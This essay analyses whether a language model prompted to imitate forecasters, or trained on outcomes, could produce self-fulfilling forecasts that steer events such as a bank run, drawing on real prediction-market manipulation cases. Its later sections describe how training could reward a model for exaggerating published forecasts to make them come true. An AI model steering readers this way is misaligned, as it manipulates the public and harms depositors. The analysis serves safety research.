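Some platform rewards depend on attention, but they mostly go to question writers. Metaculus ranks question writers by how many forecasters they attract. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, the creator of a question earns 5 units for each of the first 50 traders, according to Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*. These rewards matter little for the proposal if the user writes the question and the model supplies only the forecast.

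Another weakness of prediction markets is that traders can profit by changing other traders' minds, whether or not the predicted event happens. Participants buy shares that pay out if the event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Manifold tells traders that they can also profit by selling before the question resolves, if other people have pushed the price up. A platform that only scores stated probabilities offers no such profit, so it is probably the better one to name in a prompt.

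### One entry among hundreds

Depositors saw only the newspaper AI's forecast, so it could gain by announcing that a bank run was certain. If they saw an average of 400 forecasts instead, a single forecaster could hardly change what they did and would do best to try to be accurate.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified prediction market. Each trader submits one forecast, all at the same time. The market publishes a weighted average m, the event then happens with probability f(m), and each trader receives a proper score for his or her own forecast. For the Brier score, the argument takes only a few lines. A trader with weight w who states p has an expected score of

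p² − 2p f(m) + f(m).

Changing p also changes m, at the rate w. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the trader's best forecast, unless that forecast is 0 or 1:

p − f(m) = w f′(m)(p − ½).

The left side is the trader's inaccuracy, which shrinks in proportion to the trader's weight. The results below are for the invented bank, with equally weighted forecasters who settle near the 90% fixed point.

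| Number of forecasters | Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.6% |
| 10 | 94.8% | 92.7% |
| 400 | 90.2% | 90.1% |

Forecasters in a group of ten still exaggerate noticeably, while those in a group of 400 are nearly honest. But the 400 could just as well have settled near 10% or 60%, since the bank has fixed points there too. Having little influence removes each forecaster's reason to push the crowd toward a particular fixed point, but it doesn't determine which one the crowd reaches.

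The theorem applies only when every trader's weight is small, the scoring rule is strictly proper, and everyone knows the response function. The traders must also be in equilibrium, meaning that no trader could do better by changing only their own forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues don't show that such an equilibrium always exists. They also leave open what happens when traders forecast repeatedly or have private information, as traders on real platforms do.

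One heavy trader can make the published forecast wrong. Suppose one trader in the bank example has half the total weight and many small traders share the rest. In one equilibrium, the heavy trader forecasts 100%, the small traders forecast 93.5%, and the published forecast is 96.8%. The chance of a run is then 93.5%, as the small traders forecast, so the published forecast is too high.

An early forecast can also have more weight than its share if later participants copy it. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* reports that one of its authors, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thinks a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the crowd's median on every question. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast when a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't bias the later ones.

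Relative scores reduce the incentive further. The Peer score at Metaculus is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question. The equivalent for the Brier score, against one rival who states r, is

(p − f)² − (r − f)²,

where f is the chance of the event after publication. The unpredictability term has cancelled, because both forecasters face the same event. Making a run more certain therefore no longer helps a forecaster who agrees with the rival. One who disagrees could still gain if the outcome moved away from the rival's number, but a single entry among hundreds can't move it far.

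All this is about the author that the model imitates, but the newspaper would print the model's own answer, perhaps with no other forecast beside it. The argument therefore assumes that the model copies the habits of people who had little influence, rather than working out how a forecaster with a lot of influence could score best. That assumption seems plausible if the model has only learned to predict entries on forecasting platforms, but less so if someone has trained it to maximize a score.

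### Terms that someone else settles

A columnist can write that Northgate "faces a difficult winter" and claim to have been right whatever happens. The phrase may alarm depositors, but nobody can score it. A forecasting platform makes such vague claims harder, because its rules define what counts as Yes before anyone forecasts.

Metaculus tests a proposed question by asking whether a clairvoyant could say for certain how it resolves. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, while a question about whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050 passes. The platform's checklist for approving questions also discourages those that depend on a public figure's exact words, such as when a losing candidate will concede, because people under pressure tend to speak vaguely.

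Forecasters can't declare themselves right afterwards either, because the platform makes the final decision. For especially important questions, Metaculus may appoint an outside person or group to decide. If the facts remain unclear, or events overturn an assumption behind the question, nobody receives a score.

On Manifold, the creator of a question also resolves it, using their own judgment, and moderators overrule the creator only in exceptional circumstances. One of Manifold's example questions is whether the creator will enjoy the metaverse. Manifold also suggests that people bet on achieving their own goals, as motivation. That is a sensible use of a market, but it means the forecaster is supposed to influence the outcome. A prompt that mentions only "a prediction market" could lead the model to draw on such questions, so it should say that an independent party resolves the question.

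A question can also be alarming even when its terms are fixed. Some depositors will start to worry as soon as they read "Will Northgate Bank limit or suspend withdrawals?", even if the answer is 2%. Metaculus tells question writers to use a neutral tone and to avoid questions that would reward someone for causing harm, with exceptions where the public interest is clear. In the proposal, the user has to do this work. The criteria must also match what readers care about. A one-day limit on withdrawals during a computer failure would resolve the sample question as Yes, so a reader who took an accurate forecast as the chance of insolvency would be misled.

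### A number with little or no text

A columnist persuades mostly through prose, and entries on forecasting platforms often contain none. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* found that five of the ten highest-ranked Metaculus forecasters commented on at most 6% of the questions they forecast, and only one commented on more than 21%. On Good Judgment Open, most forecasts had a blank comment.

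Scored sources may keep quiet for competitive reasons rather than because they don't want to influence readers. A good argument helps rivals improve their forecasts, and one top-ten forecaster admitted to commenting less for this reason, especially when there was prize money. The motive hardly matters for the proposal, as long as the model learns to give only a number.

A user who also wants reasons loses much of this benefit, because the model would then have to imitate forecasters who write comments, and they aren't typical. One of the ten forecasters commented on 60% of questions. If all ten had forecast on equally many questions, this person would have written about 42% of the group's comments. Competition may also encourage misleading comments, although *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* did not describe this as urgent in 2021.

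The same paper describes a case from PredictIt, a real-money prediction market, that shows how much a piece of supporting evidence can move a price. In 2017, a group called Delphi Analytica published a dubious poll that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator. The next day, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, before ending at 70. The group denied that it wanted to move the market.

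Even a bare number can persuade people. If a forecaster with an excellent record enters 100% without comment, others may infer that she knows something they don't. A format with less text gives a model fewer ways to steer its readers, but the number can still steer them. That format would also work for any author, scored or not, so an experiment would have to vary format and source separately to find out which one reduces steering.

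### Neutral reference sources

Encyclopedias and statistical offices have no scores to maximize, but written rules restrain them. These rules mostly concern wording, so they are most useful where scores restrain authors least.

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy requires editors to describe disputes without taking sides and to give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. Its original research policy bars them from adding their own analysis. Its "not a crystal ball" rule bars them from speculating about the future but lets them report the predictions of recognized experts.

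Because of these rules, the encyclopedia prompt for Northgate is likely to produce either no number or one credited to an analyst. If the model invents the analyst, the false attribution could well influence readers more than a plain guess would.

Neutrality in Wikipedia's sense can also pass on other people's steering. If most newspapers have written about Northgate in alarming terms, an entry that represents them in proportion will be alarming too, even if its wording is calm. The rule limits the editor's own slant but does little to correct one that most published sources share.

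The 2018 edition of the UK's Code of Practice for Statistics, which covers the Office for National Statistics, requires producers to present statistics impartially and objectively, announce release dates in advance, and keep ministers' statements separate from the figures. The last two rules make it harder to time or package a release for political effect. A prompt can get a model to imitate the office's style but not to follow its release schedule, because the model answers whenever someone asks.

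The Office for National Statistics publishes figures about the future, such as population projections, but tells readers that these are not forecasts. They show what would happen if certain assumptions about births, deaths and migration held. A model imitating the office might similarly calculate how long Northgate's reserves would last if customers kept withdrawing money at last month's rate. That calculation could be useful, but it is not a forecast, and a careless reader could easily mistake it for a prediction that the reserves will run out.

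### Choosing among the sources

| Source | Reward | Audience | Influence per entry | Free text | Fit to forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform entry | Score, rank, sometimes prize money | Mostly other forecasters | Usually small | Often none | Good |
| Crowd aggregate | None of its own | Journalists, officials, the public | Large, but no single participant controls it | None | Good |
| Individual with a good record | Score, reputation, career prospects | Followers and clients | Potentially large | Varies | Good |
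| Encyclopedia | Standing among other editors | The public | Large on popular pages | A lot, under neutrality rules | Poor |
| Statistical office | Public trust and continued funding | Government, markets, the press | Large | Some, in a fixed style | Poor, apart from projections |

Forecasters with good records are more accurate on average, but they also attract followers. Manifold advises new traders to follow successful ones and watch how they bet. The argument that scored sources steer less because they have little influence is therefore weakest for the forecaster ranked 9th of 3,100, who may be the most accurate person the user could describe.

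If only the number is needed, the crowd aggregate looks like a better choice. Metaculus's Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so one extreme forecast barely changes it. No single person chooses the published figure, though many people may react to it. The Community Prediction also excludes bots' forecasts by default, so a model predicting it is less likely to be imitating another AI. The crowd can still share a bias, which a model predicting its median would share too.

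Asking for the crowd's forecast instead of its best members' forecasts may reduce accuracy only slightly. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for the Community Prediction and 0.107 for an aggregate that weighted forecasters individually. A user could therefore end the Northgate prompt with "Community Prediction:" instead of "Participant's probability of Yes:", and stop the model after the number.

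## Can good scores favour forecasters who influence events?

A model asked to write as a forecaster with an excellent record must infer what kind of person earns one. Skill is the obvious explanation, but the forecaster may also have been lucky, picked easy questions or influenced the events. Any of these lowers an average Brier score, and the average alone doesn't show which did. If influence is common among people with excellent records, asking for an excellent forecaster makes the model more likely to imitate someone who got good scores by changing events.

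Easy questions and luck can both improve a forecaster's score, but these effects are manageable. Someone who answers only questions about events with a 5% chance, and says 5% each time, can expect a score of 0.0475 without any special knowledge. Comparing forecasters on the same questions removes this advantage, and luck averages out as a record gets longer. A longer record doesn't remove the advantage of influence, because someone who can change events may be able to do so repeatedly.

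### How many top forecasters would be influencers?

Suppose that 5% of the people on a platform can influence the events they forecast. Ordinary forecasters have an average Brier score of 0.20 and influencers 0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in both groups. These numbers are invented, but a little influence is enough to produce a gap of 0.03. An ordinary forecaster who correctly gives each event a 28% chance expects a score of 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20. An influencer who lowers each event's chance from 28% to 22%, then forecasts 22%, expects about 0.17.

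Now a user picks out everyone with a score below 0.155. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, about 23% of the influencers score that low, compared with 1.2% of the ordinary forecasters. On a platform with 10,000 people, the user would pick about 113 influencers and 116 others. Influencers would then make up 49% of the people the user would want the model to imitate, although they are only 5% of the platform.

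Influencers' share of the top group falls quickly if influence seldom improves their scores. Most participants cannot affect next month's inflation rate or a foreign election. If influencers gain their 0.03 on only one question in twenty, their average score is 0.1985, and they make up about 6% of the top group.

| What the influencers can do | Their average score | Their share of forecasters below 0.155 |
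|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 5% |
| Move one event in twenty from 28% to 22% | 0.1985 | 6% |
| Decide one event in twenty outright | 0.19 | 15% |
| Move every event from 28% to 22% | 0.17 | 49% |

The selection argument is therefore a serious objection to imitating the best forecasters at a company where people forecast their own projects, but a fairly weak one on a general platform for forecasting world affairs.

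Longer records make the problem worse when influencers can move many of the events. Luck alone would give the scores of equally skilled forecasters a standard deviation of about 0.02 over 100 questions of this kind, and about 0.01 over 400. If luck explains the whole spread and the user takes the best 2.3% of forecasters, as in the original example, then with 400 questions each, influencers who can move every event would make up about 97% of that group. Those who can move one event in twenty would still make up only about 7%.

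Relative scores reduce the reward for mild influence. If rivals say 28% and the influencer has quietly lowered the chance to 22%, her expected lead over them is (0.28 − 0.22)², or 0.0036, about an eighth of the 0.03 she gained before. But if she can decide the outcome, a relative score gives her a reason to cause whatever her rivals think unlikely. She would lead by 0.08 if she prevented the 28% event and by 0.52 if she made it happen.

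### Accurate predictions that do harm

A forecaster may unintentionally influence events in a way that improves its score. In medicine, this can happen when doctors act on a prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients because of the side effects. The hospital builds a statistical model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and treats only the patients with good predicted survival.

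Patients with fast-growing tumors died sooner in the past, so the hospital no longer gives them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The hospital now withholds it from the patients who would have benefited, and they die sooner, as the model predicted.

Suppose the two groups are equally large. When everyone got the therapy, 60% of patients with slow tumors and 40% of those with fast ones survived six months. Once the hospital stops treating fast tumors, only 20% of those patients survive that long. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. The change in treatment raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.71.

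The Brier score also improves, from 0.24 to 0.22, even though the model still gives patients with fast tumors a 40% chance and is now off by 20 percentage points. For these patients, the unpredictability term falls by 0.08 because their deaths are easier to predict, while the error adds only 0.04. Anyone judging the model by either measure would conclude that it was working well.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a harmful model can keep or improve its AUC in a simple setting, where the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses one yes-or-no feature of the patient. In their simulations, this happened without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

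Selecting forecasters by score can penalize useful influence as well as reward the harmful kind. If a hospital successfully treats people whom a model flags as likely to have a heart attack, many of them won't have one, and the model's AUC falls. Similarly, if someone on a forecasting platform warned of bank runs early enough for regulators to prevent them, her record would look poor, and a user who asked for top forecasters would leave her out.

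A loss of calibration is a better warning sign. A model is calibrated if, for example, the events to which it gives a 40% chance happen 40% of the time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then its use made no difference to outcomes. The radiotherapy model is now miscalibrated, because the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival survive 20% of the time.

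But the hospital could retrain the model on its new patients. The model would then predict 20% and be calibrated again, and neither measure would show the harm. Forecasters on a public platform are in a similar position, because they revise their forecasts, which have usually been public from the start. For hospitals, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

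### Betting on what one can change

Forecasters with money at stake have a reason to influence the outcome. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) analyzes a market in which employees bet on whether their company will finish a project on time. An employee who expects it to will buy shares that pay out if it does, and then has a reason to help the project finish on time. An employee who bets on a delay has a reason to slow the project down.

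In their model, each trader can shift the log-odds of success up or down, at a cost that rises more steeply with the size of the shift. They prove that a trader pushes toward success if and only if that trader holds more shares in success than in failure.

The extra effort and the sabotage only partly cancel out. With two equally risk-averse traders, the net push is upward when the market price is below 50% and downward when it is above. Suppose the price is 20%, the optimist's probability is 30% and the pessimist's is 13%. A small shift in the log-odds changes the optimist's probability by about twice as much as the pessimist's, because the same shift moves a probability more when it is closer to 50%. The optimist gains more from pushing, and so pushes harder.

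That moves the outcome closer to a coin toss, whereas the lone forecaster in the bank example had a reason to push it further from one. So an influential person's effect on events depends on how the platform rewards people and on who is pushing back. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that traders don't try to move the price and that everyone knows the others can interfere. They leave measuring how much manipulation happens in real markets to later work.

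A company could try to write a scoring rule that gives nobody a reason for sabotage. Suppose it pays an employee 1 minus the Brier score. One who believes that success has probability q, and says so, expects 1 − q(1 − q). This is lowest at 50%, so an employee who thinks the project will probably fail can earn more by making sure that it does. If the company adds a bonus of 1 for success, the expected payment becomes

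1 − q(1 − q) + q = 1 + q²,

which rises whenever success becomes more likely. The employee still does best to forecast honestly, because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast.

*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) shows that with n participants, any mechanism with this kind of protection can cost on the order of n times as much as one without it, presumably because everyone who could sabotage the project needs a bonus. A forecasting platform that awards points instead of money could easily give these bonuses, but it would first have to decide which outcomes are good, which is easy for a terrorist attack but awkward for an election.

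### Moving the price, the event or the settlement

A bettor can interfere with a market by changing its price, the event itself or the evidence that settles the bet. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, studies traders who move the price to sway a decision that depends on it. Moving the price doesn't improve a forecaster's Brier score unless the event then changes too. Changing the event or the evidence can improve the score directly, and there are recent cases of both.

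On October 30, 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended an earnings call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." According to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), users of the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket had been betting on which words would be said on the call, in a market worth $84,000. Armstrong said he had been following the market and wanted to get the words in before the call ended, as Tangermann reported for the website Futurism.

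The words counted even though Armstrong wasn't using them to discuss anything. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a contract on Kalshi pays out if the exact keyword appears in the official transcript. Whether or not Armstrong had a bet of his own, this distorted people's records, because anyone who had given "Web3" a high probability looked like a better judge of what Coinbase would discuss.

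A criminal case in Brooklyn concerns alleged influence over events that people had bet on. Prosecutors accuse two Cleveland Guardians pitchers of rigging pitches for bettors who wagered hundreds of thousands of dollars (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, *Two Current Major League Baseball Players Charged in Sports Betting*). The pitchers deny the charges (Tupikova, 2026, *Emmanuel Clase Trial Opens in Brooklyn Federal Court*). In early December 2026 the jury told the judge it had reached an impasse (Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026, *Jury in betting trial of Guardians' pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz*).

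Someone can interfere with how a forecast is settled without affecting the event itself. In November 2025, Polymarket users bet on whether Russia would capture an intersection in the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. Polymarket settled the bet with a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. The map briefly showed a Russian advance, which disappeared from the map after the bet paid out.

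The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that someone made an unauthorized edit on the night of November 15 and that it was gone before the next day's work began. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* infers the connection with gambling from the timing. NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* reports that trading in the market had exceeded $1.3 million.

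French police opened an investigation into another suspected case in April 2026. A Polymarket trader bet $119 on an unusually warm day in Paris and made a $21,398 profit when a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded a sudden temperature spike. No other station in the area recorded it, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). France's weather service complained to the airport police of tampering, and Polymarket switched to a sensor at a different airport. Bettors had put about $1.4 million into this contract and a similar one, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

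An event isn't always clearly separate from its settlement. Polymarket offers contracts on whether the price of Bitcoin will rise over a short period, and settles them with an outside price feed. A trader with a large bet on a rise could buy Bitcoin just before settlement to push the price up enough to win, as the research firm Four Pillars describes. The price really would move, but perhaps only long enough to settle the bet.

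*Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who trade on confidential information from those who trade on an event they could influence. Somebody who learns early of a bank's troubles and forecasts accordingly doesn't steer anything, although their record may look just as suspicious as that of someone who does. Such forecasters are a problem for the proposal because a model can imitate their style but doesn't have their information.

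### Money markets and unpaid platforms

All of these cases involved money, and the rewards for influencing an event are much smaller where people forecast for points. The Paris trader's profit was about 180 times the stake, and the stake was 20 times the trader's usual one, so in a ranking by profit this bet would outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. On a platform that averages Brier scores over 400 questions, deciding one outcome in advance improves an average of 0.20 by only 0.0005, which is too little for most people to risk a police investigation.

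A prompt that describes "a trader who has made large profits" is therefore much more likely to select a forecaster who influences events than a prompt that describes a good average score over several hundred questions. Tournaments with few questions and large prizes fall in between, because a single outcome can decide who gets the money.

Even platforms that don't pay forecasters could have many who influence the outcomes, if they ask people about their own work. Suppose a manager forecasts that her team will deliver a report by June, then makes sure that it does. She has done nothing wrong, but her good score partly reflects how well she manages, and a model that learns from her entries may come to predict that reports usually arrive on time.

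### What could a model copy from an influencer?

A model that only writes forecasts can't influence an event by heating a thermometer or editing a map, but it can copy the confidence of people who could. Suppose outsiders would give an event a 30% chance, and an insider who intends to bring it about forecasts 97%. If a model imitates the insider and also forecasts 97%, but nobody acts to bring the event about, the chance stays at 30%. The model's expected Brier score is then about 0.66, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by forecasting 50%.

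Imitating people who act on events would make a model overconfident, which its owner could discover by scoring its forecasts. It wouldn't make the model steer events, though a forecast of 97% could still frighten a bank's depositors if a newspaper printed it.

Influence through publication is more worrying because the model can reproduce it fully. If a well-known forecaster has learned to overstate the risk of certain events because her followers then make those events more likely, a model that gives the same forecasts to a large readership will have the same effect.

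One of Chan's models gives an estimate of how tempting such exaggeration is. It assumes that a published forecast moves the event's probability part of the way toward the forecast. If an event starts with a 70% chance and the forecast moves that chance a tenth of the way, a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 72.5%. If the forecast moves it three-tenths of the way, the best report is 85%, which raises the event's chance only to 74.5%. Exaggerating doesn't improve the score much unless the forecaster has a large and responsive audience, which a single entry among hundreds doesn't have.

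### Imitating lucky runs

Machine-learning researchers encountered a related problem when they trained models to act rather than forecast. One method labels records of past behavior with the reward each earned, then trains a model to predict the behavior from the label. The user then asks for behavior with a high reward, much as a user of a source prompt asks for a forecaster with a good score.

Asking a model to get a high reward works badly when chance affects the rewards. Suppose half of the people in the records accepted a certain $5, and the other half took a ticket that pays $10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every record with a reward of $10 comes from someone who took the ticket. A model asked to get $10 will therefore take the ticket too, and will earn $1 on average instead of $5.

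Paster, McIlraith and Ba described this failure in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022). To fix it, they grouped the records in a way that doesn't depend on chance and labelled each one with its group's average reward, so taking the ticket would be labelled $1. Soon afterwards, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues proposed in *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) that models condition only on the parts of an outcome that the actor can control.

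Either remedy would stop a model from imitating forecasters who were merely lucky, but wouldn't help with forecasters who influence events, and might make that problem worse. Their better average isn't due to chance, so it would remain after any grouping that removes chance, and influence over an event is something an actor controls.

The ticket example also suggests that it is a mistake for a source prompt to describe how well the unfinished forecast turned out. If the Northgate prompt gave the forecaster's eventual score on this question as 0.01, the only consistent answers would be 10% and 90%, whatever the evidence about the bank. A score of zero would require 0% or 100%. Describing her record on several hundred other questions doesn't force the model toward an extreme.

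### Choosing a cleaner record

The user can describe a record that influence couldn't have improved, such as ranking 9th on questions about earthquakes, comets and foreign census results instead of 9th of 3,100 overall. In the invented example, this would bring the influencers' share of the top group back down to 5%. Some would remain because an influencer can also be good at forecasting earthquakes.

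The filter reduces relevance, since someone who forecasts earthquakes well may know little about banks. Questions about total deposits in a country's banking system would be more relevant, and it would still be hard for one participant to affect the answers.

Whether one person could change the official answer is a more useful test of whether people can tamper with a question than its subject alone. Someone with a lighter could warm a temperature sensor in Paris, even though nobody could warm the whole city. A single speaker could change the answer in the Coinbase market, and a single editor could change it in the Myrnohrad one. One person couldn't change the answer to a question that used an average over fifty weather stations, or to one that used most national statistics.

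The prompt could also say that the platform keeps every forecast sealed until the question resolves. Readers can't react to a forecast they haven't seen, so a good record on such a platform can't come from self-fulfilling forecasts. Forecasters could still earn good scores by acting on events directly, but a model can't fully copy that behavior.

Asking for the crowd's median also helps, because a few influencers hardly move it. Giving more weight to people with better records brings the selection problem back, because influencers also gain weight, and on Metaculus such weights added almost no accuracy. But no aggregate can undo influence over the event. If a crowd learns that a chief executive plans to read out the words, its median should rise.

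Platforms can also bar people from forecasting on questions they could affect. Levin and colleagues report that some betting venues ban more kinds of insider conduct than US authorities may be able to pursue. Such rules are hard to enforce against anonymous accounts, and the Paris trader deleted their account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

For the Northgate question, the people to exclude are the bank's officers, its regulators and its largest depositors, any of whom could help bring about a limit on withdrawals. The user can write in the prompt that the forecaster has no connection with the bank. This removes the most obvious influencers from the authors the model might imitate, but the newspaper will still print the model's forecast where depositors can read it, so the model may be able to affect an outcome that no ordinary participant could have affected.

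## Can the model steer even when the author it imitates would not?

Keeping Northgate's officers out of the prompt only removes steering that comes from the author. The model may also have a tendency to steer that its own training left behind, and this could show up in a forecast written as someone who would never try to influence depositors. If aₛ is the amount of steering that source s would do, and mₛ is what the model adds when it imitates that source, then

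expected steering = Σₛ P(s | prompt) × (aₛ + mₛ).

A source prompt changes the weights P(s | prompt). It reduces steering by giving less weight to authors with a large aₛ, but if the model adds the same amount of steering whichever author it imitates, the prompt can't reduce that added steering.

Suppose the columnist adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a bank run for effect, the commenter adds 5 and the scored forecaster adds none. With the weights from the earlier example (60%, 30% and 10%), the average steering from the authors is 7.5 points. The platform layout reduces it to about 1.3 points. If the model also adds 4 points of its own in every case, the total falls from 11.5 to about 5.3. Even if the model imitated only authors who don't steer, its own 4 points would remain.

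These numbers are invented, and the model's own contribution could well be zero. To judge whether it is, we have to look at what each stage of training rewards.

### What does predicting text reward?

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a developer adjusts the model to give a higher probability to text that already exists. If the model gives a high probability to "90%" where an old article has "10%", the article stays the same and the model gets a worse score. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an essay on what this kind of training encourages, calls pretraining on human text consequence-blind because the model's predictions have no effects that could improve its score.

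The essay distinguishes steering from foresight. Pretraining rewards foresight, because a model predicts the next move in a chess game better if it works out how the game might continue. But the model gets no reward for making the rest of the game easier to predict.

An example adapted from a comment under the essay shows the difference. Suppose half of the training documents begin "The bank has closed" and always continue with the same sentence. The other half begin "The bank is open" and continue with one of 16 equally likely sentences. A model that gives each opening a 50% chance has an average loss of 1 bit on the opening and 2 bits on the continuation (lower is better). If it gives "The bank has closed" a 90% chance instead, its loss on the opening rises to about 1.7 bits. Its loss on the continuation is still 2 bits, because training scores it on the real documents, half of which still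 begin "The bank is open". Favoring the more predictable story therefore only increases the model's total loss.

Consequence-blind training doesn't make the output harmless. If the model imitates somebody who wants to frighten depositors, it will write frightening text. But that steering belongs to aₛ, and the user can reduce it by choosing another author.

The argument weakens once the training data includes text written by AI. Suppose a newspaper prints an earlier model's forecast of 90%, depositors panic, and the next model trains on both the forecast and the news of the run. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a deployed model's predictions change the data later used to retrain it. The text is fixed before the new model trains on it, so the new model gets no reward for influencing anything. But it can learn that forecasts by models like itself tend to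 come true once people read them. The essay leaves open how this would affect the model's behavior.

Hubinger and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion about pretraining, even on purely historical data. They agree that such data don't favor models that account for their own effect on the world. But the data don't favor models that ignore this effect either, because they contain no cases where the model's prediction should have changed the outcome and didn't. Several kinds of model would fit the past equally well and differ only once people read their forecasts. Here is how three of them would handle the invented bank, if each would put the chance of a run at 30% with no forecast published.

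| How the model chooses its forecast | Question about the past | Forecast printed in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 30% | 30% |
| Looks for a number that stays accurate after publication | 30% | 10%, 60% or 90% |
| Looks for the best expected Brier score | 30% | 100% |

Developers can't tell these models apart by their scores, no matter how much they train them on past events. Which model they get depends on how training generalizes to situations the training data didn't cover.

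There is a decent argument that training would weaken a model's habit of steering before the habit became effective. A model that only half understood its situation would sometimes try to influence events during training, where this can't work, and lose accuracy. The argument fails for a model that can reliably tell training from real use, because that model would never try to steer during training. A model also doesn't need to invent the idea of allowing for the effect of its own predictions. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, the training data probably include people who do this when they make predictions.

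*How LLMs are and are not myopic* accepts that a consequence-blind training goal doesn't guarantee a consequence-blind model, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears. The essay's main claim, about what pretraining rewards, seems right. Both sides are guessing about whether the resulting model ignores its effects. I think pretraining alone is more likely to produce a model that does, since ignoring them takes less work and is never penalized.

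With a source prompt, the model has to predict what the forecaster would enter on the platform. If she first reads the newspaper that prints the model's forecast, her entry may depend on that forecast. A model that allowed for this could give either 90% or 10% and be right about her entry. The user can prevent this by giving her entry a date before the newspaper comes out.

### What does training on outcomes reward?

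Developers now train models specifically to forecast, using reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn high rewards more likely. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters makes four separate forecasts of each event. Once the outcome is known, each forecast gets a logarithmic score, and training makes the forecasts that scored above the average of the four more likely.

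Suppose the four forecasts of a bank run are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and no run happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16, which average 0.075. The first forecast is 0.065 better than the average and the last is 0.085 worse, so training pushes the model toward lower probabilities in similar cases.

If the question is about the past, the model's forecast can't change the outcome, so influence can't earn a reward, just as it can't in pretraining. Most work on such forecasters has used questions about past events. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, describe an earlier project that trained a 14-billion-parameter model on more than 110,000 resolved events from Polymarket, with a Brier-score reward. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) used just over 2,100 Polymarket questions but let the model search the web, with filters to hide anything published after each question's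 cutoff. Calibration improved by 30–40%, and the model learned to search less often. It finished slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, although a margin of 0.002 on 265 questions could easily be luck. *AlphaBet* (2026) extends the method to forecasts of the same event at several dates, so the model also learns when to revise a forecast.

These experiments show that outcome rewards can improve forecasting, but not that they teach steering. There is no obvious reason why rewards on past questions would teach it.

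Training on outcomes can have other side effects that matter to depositors. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that after enough of this training, models may start giving forecasts close to 0% or 100%. The paper treats this as a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and suggests ending training early. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, mentions a different failure, in which the model falls back on base rates because a single yes-or-no outcome gives little information about which of its steps were useful. A model that always said 99% would frighten readers without having any tendency to steer, but someone who saw only the forecast could easily confuse this fault with steering.

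### Live questions and published forecasts

Han and colleagues built FutureWorld, a system that trains models on events that haven't happened yet. Every day it collects about 2,000 questions from 72 websites and keeps 500, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. At 8 p.m. the model searches the web and gives its probabilities. At 8:30 p.m. the next day the system looks up the answers, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Three open-source models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

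This is closer to a situation in which influence could be rewarded, but the system stores the forecasts until the outcomes arrive, and publishing them isn't part of the training loop. Even if people read the forecasts, they couldn't change the weather in Dallas. For influence to earn a reward, people must see the forecast in time to react, their reaction must change the outcome, and the developer must train the model on that outcome. A company that published its model's daily forecasts and kept training on the results would meet all three conditions, perhaps without noticing.

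How strongly this would reward steering depends on how the model is trained. Suppose a developer has the model make one forecast per question, publishes it, and compares its score with the model's average on other questions. For the invented bank, a forecast of 100% has an expected Brier score of 0.054, while a forecast of 90% has 0.090. Lower scores are better, so training would reinforce the exaggerated forecast of 100%.

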